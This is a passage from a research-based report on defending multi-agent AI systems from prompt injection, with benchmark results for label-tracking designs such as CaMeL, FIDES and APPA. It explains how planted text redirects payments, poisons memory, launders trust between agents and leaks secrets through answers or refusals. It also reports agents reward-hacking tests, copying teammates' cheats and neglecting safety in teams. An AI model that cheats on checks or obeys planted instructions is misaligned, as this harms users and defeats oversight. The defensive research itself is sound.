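- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data led to it.
- A call that sends data to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

The rules can treat the parts of a call differently. For example, when the agent sends a message, the rules may require the decision to send it and the choice of recipient to be trusted, but allow the body to contain text from the web.

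When part of a tool's result would tighten the label on the planner's context, FIDES stores that part in a variable. For example, the planner might see the date and amount of a bank transfer but not the description that a stranger typed. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unopened or have a quarantined model work on it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer make payments.

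The planner can sometimes get the information it needs from the quarantined model without opening the variable. FIDES can restrict the model's answer to a fixed form and record that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer to "does this email contain an invoice?" carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence, so a policy may allow actions based on it.

The two designs compare as follows:

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
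|---|---|---|
| When the planner chooses the steps | Before any tool runs | One step at a time |
| What the planner can see | The user's request | The request, results that don't tighten its label, and any variable it opens |
| What the labels record | Where a value came from and who may read it | Whether a value is trusted and who may read it |
| Main limitation | The planner can't react to what it finds | Opening outside text costs the planner its powers |

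CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, such as requiring that a value come from a particular source. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's protection therefore depends on the correctness of many separately written policies. FIDES applies a more uniform rule, but someone still has to label the data and decide which tools are consequential.

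### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a standard attack in which the planted text names the agent's own tools. An ordinary agent without protection carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES with its policy checks carried out none. An ordinary agent with the same labels and checks also carried out none, while FIDES without the checks carried out 21. The checks therefore provided the security, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent get more work done while the checks were on:

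| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Results were worse in banking because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names or opened something it didn't need. FIDES did better with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It completed on average 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o.

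The zero partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. The invoice firm would have to guess which fields a criminal might use. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, for example because the planted text had changed only the wording of a message and not what the agent did. Excluding such cases is fair in a test of control over actions, but a changed message can still mislead whoever reads it.

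Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. They also consider the usual comparison unfair, because researchers score the protected agent on what it can do without human help, then compare it with an unprotected agent that in practice would need a person to approve each consequential step.

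AgentDojo has become less useful as a test of defences. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left it out because current leading models resist its planted instructions even without a defence, and tested two configurations of FIDES on newer benchmarks instead. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, few or no attacks succeeded with ordinary prompts, but 5% to 31% succeeded when the prompts encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office scenarios, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs.

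Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both configurations and left some routes open, so these results don't show that the label mechanism failed. One policy, for example, didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. Bench-Corp also tests conditions that the policies didn't express, such as doing a step exactly once. A label system stops only what its policy covers, and a real firm's first policy will probably have gaps too.

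### Answers and refusals that reveal secrets

Even a complete set of labels can miss leaks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed 25 small example agents and verified every result with the proof checker Isabelle. One agent reads the user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks a quarantined model to draft a reply using both, and sends it. The plan is not malicious, but text planted in the email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply.

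Tags like CaMeL's stop this leak. The draft depends on the notes, so it counts as private, and the monitor (the program that checks each call) blocks it from being sent. But the monitor also blocks the legitimate reply, so this agent is secure only because it can never answer the email.

A plan can also leak private data through its choice between two harmless messages. In another example, the agent sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the tag check. But if the quarantined model can read the notes, an attacker can plant text instructing it to answer 1 only when the notes contain a certain fact. The invoice firm would have this problem if it let one quarantined model read both the ledger and a supplier's email before the agent replied "owed" or "not owed". Each reply could reveal one bit, so 20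 well-chosen emails could reveal a price that takes 20 bits to store.

CaMeL's strict mode also tags a value with the conditions that led to it, which should close this route, although Dongol didn't model that mode. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES restricts only direct flows of data. They considered banning indirect flows too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then call almost no tool whose effects outsiders can see.

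A monitor's refusals can also leak information. Dongol describes an agent whose user has a private setting that determines whether the agent may use a certain internal tool. Planted text makes the agent try the tool, and an attacker who can see whether the monitor refused, perhaps through an error message or a log, learns the setting. With the draft reply, a notice that the agent tried to send something is harmless because the monitor refuses every draft, but a notice that includes the refused message can leak the notes. The invoice firm should therefore keep the details of a blocked reply out of any automatic response to the supplier.

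### The conditions for a guarantee

To separate leaks that an attack causes from disclosures that the firm intends, Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. In simplified form, let A(s, m) be everything the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker sends message m, and let A₀(s, m) be the same for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

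A(s₁, m) ≠ A(s₂, m) for some m implies A₀(s₁, m′) ≠ A₀(s₂, m′) for some m′

In other words, if no ordinary message could let someone tell two secrets apart, an attack must not let them do so either. An assistant whose job is to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test, even if planted text triggers the sending, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. The assistant fails if planted text makes it also send a password reset code.

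Dongol's main theorem guarantees relative security for any plan under these conditions:

1. Trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside, and every tool call and outside read goes through the monitor.
2. When the agent first reads outside text, the monitor withdraws every tool that planted text could make the model call, and never gives it back.
3. Each planted instruction leads to a single tool call and can't change the values that the plan uses.
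4. The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, and don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
5. The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get through, but not refusals or timing, and learns nothing from how many messages arrive.

For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop following planted text. A variant lets the monitor restore the tools when a new session begins, provided the model retains nothing it read from outside.

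Dongol's examples show why several of these strict conditions matter. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before giving up its sending tool, text planted in the email can make the agent send the secret out. If planted text can trigger a small program that overwrites a stored value, that program can put a secret into a message the plan was already going to send, and withdrawing other tools doesn't prevent this.

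Approval is safer when it specifies the exact action. If the accountant approves "one payment", planted text can trigger a different payment that uses up the approval before the plan reaches the intended one. The monitor will refuse any such substitute if the accountant approves the exact amount and account. For outgoing messages, Dongol proved that approving the exact text prevents leaks through content, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something.

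The theorem's most important limit for the invoice firm is that it covers only leaks. A hijacked agent that pays a thief without revealing anything counts as relatively secure, and so does a monitor that refuses every call. The definition can also be too permissive about leaks. If the reference agent will tell anyone whether a guessed price is right, an attacker can distinguish any two prices by guessing one of them, so the definition accepts an attack that reveals the exact price at once. Dongol's stricter version rejects this attack by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

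### Planning with the labels in view

Withdrawing tools protects the firm but leaves it with an agent that can do less and less. Kravchenko and colleagues set out why. Let the label on an agent's context be (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its output and t is its level of trust. After the agent reads something labelled (R′, t′), the label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

As the agent reads, the label's set of permitted readers can only shrink and its trust level can only fall. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most 11 times, after which nobody may receive the output and the agent can take no trusted action. If the label blocks a call, further reading cannot unblock it. Military systems had the same problem with the high-water mark, a classification level that rose as a process read more sensitive data and never came back down.

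The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the job. One remedy is Prudentia, a version Kolluri and colleagues built that shows the planner the label on its context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of outside text, which then counts as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten without asking for approval each time. The planner can open the text without asking anyone when no consequential action will follow.

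With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals to FIDES's 37, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a web-browsing test, planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the WASP tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues note that FIDES does about as well on them.

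The approval counts are for a case with no attack, in which the person always says yes. They understate the risk of endorsement, which replaces ten decisions with one. If the accountant endorses an email that contains planted text, every later action based on it counts as trusted. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown, and planted text in a long email would be harder to spot. Endorsement seems reasonable for a colleague's to-do list, but not for an invoice from outside.

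### Ways back from a blocked call

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, keeps the rule that labels only tighten and tries to restore the agent's ability to act by other means. When its monitor blocks a call, it searches for permitted ways forward and reports them to the agent:

- If the call requires an earlier step, such as a manager's sign-off, the agent can complete that step first.
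- An approver can authorise the exact call once, without loosening the label for anything else. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.
- A program that the firm has registered in advance can clean the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can do the risky reading in a disposable copy of itself, which Kravchenko and colleagues call a child branch.

A child branch starts with everything its parent has read and the parent's label. As the child reads, its own label tightens but the parent's doesn't. When the child finishes, it can return an answer in a form the parent chose beforehand, such as yes or no, a number within limits, or an item from a list. The system then discards everything else the child read. If the firm's policy accepts answers of that form as trusted, the parent keeps all its powers.

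The policy should be cautious about this because the check covers only the form of the answer, so a hijacked child can return any false answer that fits. A false answer to "is this email an invoice?" wastes some time, but a false account number sends the payment to a thief, and it passes the check because it has the same number of digits as Harcourt's.

APPA also checks a call before it runs, using the label the agent would have afterwards. Bench-Corp includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

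In tests with three recent models, APPA completed 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 36% to 46% for the two FIDES configurations. On AgentThreatBench it completed 64% to 77%. No attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 runs. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested recovery routes, completion on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 35%, and removing only the child branches lowered it to 56.5%. Attacks still never succeeded, so the recovery routes account for much of APPA's usefulness and the blocking accounts for its security.

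The size of APPA's lead over FIDES on Bench-Corp is less informative, because the benchmark concentrates on situations that APPA was built to handle. On AgentThreatBench, with the DeepSeek model and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of tasks and APPA completed 64.2%. The 1,320 runs also reuse 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 1,320 different tasks would be.

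### An invoice that waits until Tuesday

Deleting a child branch or starting a fresh session removes outside text from a model's context, but not from anywhere the agent has already saved it. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a document made the assistant store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made the assistant send the user's messages to the attacker.

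Girrens and Wang illustrate the same danger with an invoice. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains a criminal's account number and a planted instruction. Nothing happens until Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. If the planner rereads the saved invoice, it may obey the instruction. If it doesn't, the payment may still go to the criminal's account.

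The SPA system saves each result with its labels and gives later planners only a description, such as "invoice details from Monday". A planner can refer to the saved item in its plan, but SPA retrieves the actual value, with its original labels, only while the plan is running. Tuesday's planner therefore never receives the planted instruction, and the account number is still marked as coming from outside.

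Like CaMeL, SPA has the planner write a complete plan before any tool runs. SPA then checks the labels through the whole plan, including the conditions that determine which branch runs, so it should also catch a secret that leaks through a choice between two harmless messages. If any check fails, SPA abandons the request. It doesn't return the reason to the planner or allow a second attempt, because an attacker could use that feedback to steer the planner towards a plan that passes.

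Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that run over several requests. With label checks on, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the extended version and never on the original. Hiding the saved text from the planner did little to prevent its reuse. When a later request needed a saved result that was available, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

The checks themselves reduced the share of completed tasks much more. Without an attack, it fell from 53% to 29% on the original test and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended one. Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside data to an action requiring trusted data, as paying an invoice normally does. For such a system to be useful, the invoice firm would have to base its payments on the payee records and have a person check by telephone whenever a supplier's account number really had changed.

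## What happens when agents pass work to one another

CaMeL and FIDES each confine a single agent, but the invoice firm has four agents and an orchestrator, and much of their work is asking one another to do things. Each request loses some information. For example, the orchestrator has the clerk's own words, but the payment agent has only what the orchestrator told it.

### Orders that look like the user's

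Suppose the clerk types "sort out the Harcourt invoice". The orchestrator finds a new account number in Harcourt's email and tells the payment agent to update the payee record with it and then pay. The clerk never asked for the change. But the payment agent is a subagent, an agent that another agent instructs, and the orchestrator's instruction arrives where a user's message would be. A classifier that watches only the payment agent would see a clear order naming the supplier and the action, which is the kind of consent that auto mode's rules require.

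Anthropic runs the auto mode classifier at the moment of delegation, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. If the orchestrator has added something the user didn't authorise, the classifier can block the delegation. The subagent's actions then go through the usual checks. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because planted text may have hijacked it partway through a task that was harmless at the start. If the classifier finds something suspicious, it puts a security warning in front of the results for the orchestrator to read, rather than discarding them.

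It makes sense to refuse a risky delegation but only attach a warning to a subagent's report. Refusing a delegation does little harm, because nothing has happened yet and the orchestrator can make a narrower request. By the time the subagent returns, its actions have taken effect, and discarding its report wouldn't undo them. But a warning is only more text for the orchestrator to consider, so if the extraction agent returns a thief's account number, the orchestrator might still use it.

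### The confused deputy

The mail agent can't pay anyone, but it may be able to ask an agent that can. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem in a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept its usage statistics in a system directory and so had permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills with debugging output.

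Checking the file name wouldn't have worked well, because the compiler's programmers would have needed a list of every sensitive file that anyone might ever put in the directory, and a user could have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and nothing tied each file to the right source.

The remedy is to pass the authority along with the request. University of Texas lecture slides titled *The Confused Deputy* describe a launcher program that opens the debugging file with its own limited permissions, then gives the compiler the open file instead of a file name. A launcher that can't open the billing file can't give the compiler that file. Engineers call a reference that carries permission to use its target a capability.

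Taking away the mail agent's payment tool achieves very little if the invoice firm's payment agent will pay any invoice another agent names, because a criminal who hijacks the mail agent can have it request a payment. With capabilities, the ledger agent would match the invoice to an order and issue a single-use permission to pay up to the amount owed on that invoice into Harcourt's recorded account. The payment agent couldn't pay without this permission, which the mail agent couldn't issue.

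### Authority that can only shrink

A more general rule is that delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express this as a set of operations. When agent i delegates to agent j, the delegated task gets:

- Tools: T_i ∩ T_j, only those that both agents may use.
- Data: Θ_i ∩ Θ_j, only what both may read.
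- Budget: min(B_i, B_j), the smaller of what i has left and what j may spend.
- Approval: required if either agent's rules require it.
- Security profile: the stricter of the two.

Suppose the orchestrator may read the ledger and make payments, and has $50,000 left. The payment agent may make payments and edit payee records, has a limit of $10,000, and needs a person's approval above $5,000. When the orchestrator delegates a task to it, the payment agent may pay out up to $10,000 in total for that task, with approval above $5,000, and may not edit payee records. Tripathi and colleagues prove that these are the loosest terms that satisfy both agents' rules, much as two military labels have a lowest label that dominates both.

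Taking the smaller budget isn't enough when several agents work at once. An orchestrator with $10,000 left could start five payment agents and give each of them $10,000. Every delegation would obey the rule, but the five could spend $50,000 between them. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a condition for the whole group:

b_own + Σ b_j ≤ B_remaining

Here b_own is what the orchestrator keeps and b_j is what it sets aside for subagent j. The software must reserve each amount in an indivisible step, so two subagents can't claim the same dollars.

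The rule for tools fits some teams badly. An orchestrator that only plans and delegates needs no tools of its own, but intersecting its empty tool set with a subagent's leaves the subagent with no tools either. The firm would have to give the orchestrator every power its subagents need, which makes it a much better target for an attacker. A sensible fix would be to record separately what an agent may do and what it may ask others to do. The same problem arises at Tymshare. Intersecting the user's permissions with the compiler's would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics. Capabilities avoid this because they attach authority to each file separately.

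The proofs also assume that the system has the facts right. If someone has labelled a payment tool as read-only, the operations will combine the wrong permissions perfectly. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given the right facts)

Their algebra addresses only the last term. On their own workload, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy and completed 86.9% of tasks. An intervention could be a refusal, a restriction or a request for approval, so 94.8% isn't the share of violations it blocked outright. No delegated task had a weaker security profile than the agent that delegated it.

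### Two approved systems and a link

Narrowing an agent's authority at each step doesn't control where information goes after the agent has read it. Military engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they began connecting systems they had approved separately.

*The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) gives the standard example. System A may hold Top Secret and Secret data, system B may hold Secret and Confidential data, and the two exchange Secret data over a link. Malicious software in A could relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it to B, where malicious software could relabel it as Confidential. The file has dropped two levels, although nobody approved either system to keep Top Secret data from people with only Confidential clearances.

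On the Yellow Book's risk index, system A has a gap of 2 and needs class B2 in an open environment, while system B has a gap of 1 and needs B1. The connected network has a gap of 3, which would require B3 in a single system.

Millen assumes the worst, that a route is only as hard to attack as the hardest single system the attacker must defeat on it. He cites an argument by T. M. P. Lee that two B2 systems in a row resist attack about as well as one B3 system, provided that their flaws are independent. But two systems may run the same operating system and share its flaws. Millen's assumption is probably right for a team of agents, since they often run on the same model and one piece of planted text might work on all of them.

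A program can search for such routes. It draws a point for each level on each system and gives every possible movement of data a cost. Moving up a level or crossing a permitted link costs nothing. Moving down a level costs the system's resistance, measured on the same scale as the risk index. In the example, the costs are:

| Movement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Top Secret to Secret, inside A | 2 |
| Secret on A to Secret on B, over the link | 0 |
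| Secret to Confidential, inside B | 1 |

The cost of a route is the largest cost of any single step along it, which here is 2. The risk of moving data from Top Secret to Confidential is 3. Because the route's cost is lower than the risk, the network has a cascade.

For larger networks, Millen uses a standard shortest-path method. Number the points, and let P_k(i, j) be the cost of the easiest route from i to j that passes only through points 1 to k. Then

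P_k(i, j) = min( P_{k−1}(i, j), max( P_{k−1}(i, k), P_{k−1}(k, j) ) )

For each point, the program compares the best route it has found so far with a new route through that point, and keeps the one that is easier for the attacker. The new route is as hard as the harder of its two halves. Once it has considered every point, the program compares each route's difficulty with the risk of moving data between its ends. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of points, and *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a faster method for large networks.

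A very secure system elsewhere on the network doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. *Modelling and Detecting the Cascade Vulnerability Problem using Soft Constraints* (Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2004) describes a network of four systems, one of which is strong enough to hold all three levels. The attacker goes around it, through a weak system that holds only Secret data. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the weak system, because the file stays Secret while it is there.

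Millen also shows that engineers can't always treat a group of systems as a single strong system, even if the group as a whole has been found safe. Data may enter and leave the group by a route that doesn't rely on its strongest member's protections. Treating the group as one system is safe if every member that handles more than one level is strong enough for the group's whole range of levels. This matters to the invoice firm when it buys an "accounts agent" that is really a team of agents, because a good result for the best-protected member is little evidence that the others are safe.

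Engineers can remove a cascade by cutting the link or making it one-way, so that Secret data can move from B to A but not back. They can also strengthen either system until it could safely hold the full range. *The Cascade Vulnerability problem* (Gritzalis and Spinellis, 1997) mentions end-to-end encryption as another option, since it lets two systems communicate without opening unnecessary routes through the ones in between. Finding the cheapest set of repairs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network, but a firm with five agents can try all the combinations.

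The invoice firm could create a cascade without any malicious software. Suppose it adds a level called Internal, between Public and Confidential, for notes that all staff may read. Separate tests show that the ledger agent's notes seldom reveal prices and that the mail agent's replies to suppliers seldom reveal anything important from the notes. The firm then gives both agents a shared notes folder. The ledger agent writes that Harcourt charges more than its main rival, and the mail agent mentions this while asking Harcourt for a discount. Each agent has made only a small error, but together they have passed a fact from the confidential ledger to a supplier.

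A search would find this route if someone had listed the folder as a link. Listing the links is harder for agents than for military networks, because agents can create new ones, as OpenAI's agents did when they communicated through a service meant for fetching software. Agents also have no equivalent of a B2 certificate, so any estimate of their resistance is a guess. The search is still worth doing, because even with rough numbers it would show that the ledger and the suppliers are only two steps apart.

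### Separate channels for instructions and data

A similar problem affects the trustworthiness of data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the planning model. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The orchestrator then passed a summary to a notification agent.

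CaMeL worked correctly inside the first two agents, whose plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applications to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent had marked as untrusted became trusted when it reached the next.

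They also prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, there is some user request for which that data can shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes that users may ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, which most useful systems allow.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into two parts: a message that the subagent's planning model reads, and a set of variables whose contents it never sees. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they are passed to the subagent. In the invoice firm, the orchestrator's message could be "pay the supplied invoice", with the amount and account number in variables.

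Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 attacks, all cases of boundary laundering. The attacks weren't designed to exploit this gap, so an attacker who knew about it would probably succeed more often.

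The cost in completed work depended heavily on the model:

| Harmless tasks completed | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's row covers only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, perhaps because the test looked like an attack. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Most of the drop therefore comes from CaMeL itself, at least on that test, and the stronger models are less affected by it.

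As with a single CaMeL agent, many failures came from planning before seeing any results. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as readings for a different period, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway. At the invoice firm, the orchestrator could ask for Harcourt's March invoice, receive April's, and pay it.

The zero result also applies only to attacks that change what the agents do. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the tests without rules on which data each tool may accept, so a false account number could still have gone through as a variable. Multi-CaMeL carries the labels that such rules need. The design also assumes a strict hierarchy, in which each agent takes requests from one other agent, so it doesn't yet cover agents that share a notes folder or a group chat.

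### Responsibility divided among nine agents

These rules govern what agents can pass to one another, but a router also relies on trust levels, which a firm would normally set by testing each agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They ran each experiment with five Anthropic models, with every agent in a team using the same model.

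In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would alone cost $108,000, which exceeds the $100,000 budget for all 100. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

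A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and compared the share of sepsis cases that the finished programs caught:

| Model | Team compared with single agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
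| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another in the study, so a firm can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's general ability or from one good result.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patients. When they found that it was missing sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour, since a well-trained agent is supposed to stay within its assigned task. At the invoice firm, the extraction agent might notice that Harcourt's account number has changed, but its job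 is only to copy the number. The ledger agent checks that the firm owes the money, and the payment agent pays it.

Having the agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent whose instructions also stressed safety.

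Giving a safety lead access to everything conflicts with least privilege, and an attacker who hijacked the lead would control the whole system. The sepsis program needed someone who could rewrite it, because a bad program would keep sending patients home. An invoice can usually wait a day, so the invoice firm could try a lead that can read every agent's work and stop a payment but can't make or change one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

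### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from their teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

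When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submitted code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did. An orchestrator that tells its agents how it will check their work may therefore encourage them to satisfy the check instead of doing the job.

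In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record, 59 went on to cheat. Copying was much more common when a cheat was marked "accepted", apparently because agents treat the mark as permission. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails. The obvious precaution is to keep rejected work where other agents can't read it.

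Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the code was marked "accepted". Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after the same three rounds was 12%. Warnings worked much less well against a cheat marked as accepted. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat after one warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no mark.

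The habit persisted most within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This is another reason for the invoice firm to start a new copy of each agent for every invoice.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. The results don't show how often an accounts team would go wrong, so the firm would have to test its agents together,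 using the records and messages they will see at work.

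## How risk ratings are gamed

Vaid's agents cheated because they could see which test their code had to pass. Anyone who gains from a wrong risk rating may be tempted to do something similar. At the invoice firm, a clerk who wants the strongest model could reword a request until the router sends it to that model. A criminal could write an invoice so that paying it looks routine. An agent whose payment needs approval could tell the reviewer that the clerk has already agreed to it. The accountant means no harm, but might approve every prompt unread to get through the day.

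### When faking a signal pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which marks each case 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant, whose true case is x, studies f and may present a different case y, at a cost of c(x, y). The Contestant's best choice is the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

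The Jury wants to give each case x the mark it deserves, whatever the Contestant presents. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises the mark f by 2, so the Contestant fakes whenever it can present an acceptable case with less than 2 units of effort. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

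Suppose the invoice firm's router skips the phone call for a change of account number when the request looks safe. It could rely on any of three signals, with invented costs here for a thief who wants to fake them:

| Signal | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|
| Calm, routine wording | $1 |
| A message from Harcourt's real mailbox | $2,000 |
| Confirmation from someone who answers Harcourt's number on file | $60,000 |

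A thief trying to steal a $40,000 invoice payment will fake the wording and break into the mailbox, but won't spend $60,000 to take over the phone line. For a $300 invoice, the mailbox alone would be enough protection. A signal is therefore safe only if faking it costs more than the thief can gain. That gain includes every payment the firm sends to the new account before Harcourt complains, so the firm should compare the cost of faking the signal with several months of invoices. Wording is the worst of the three signals, although it is the easiest for a language model to judge.

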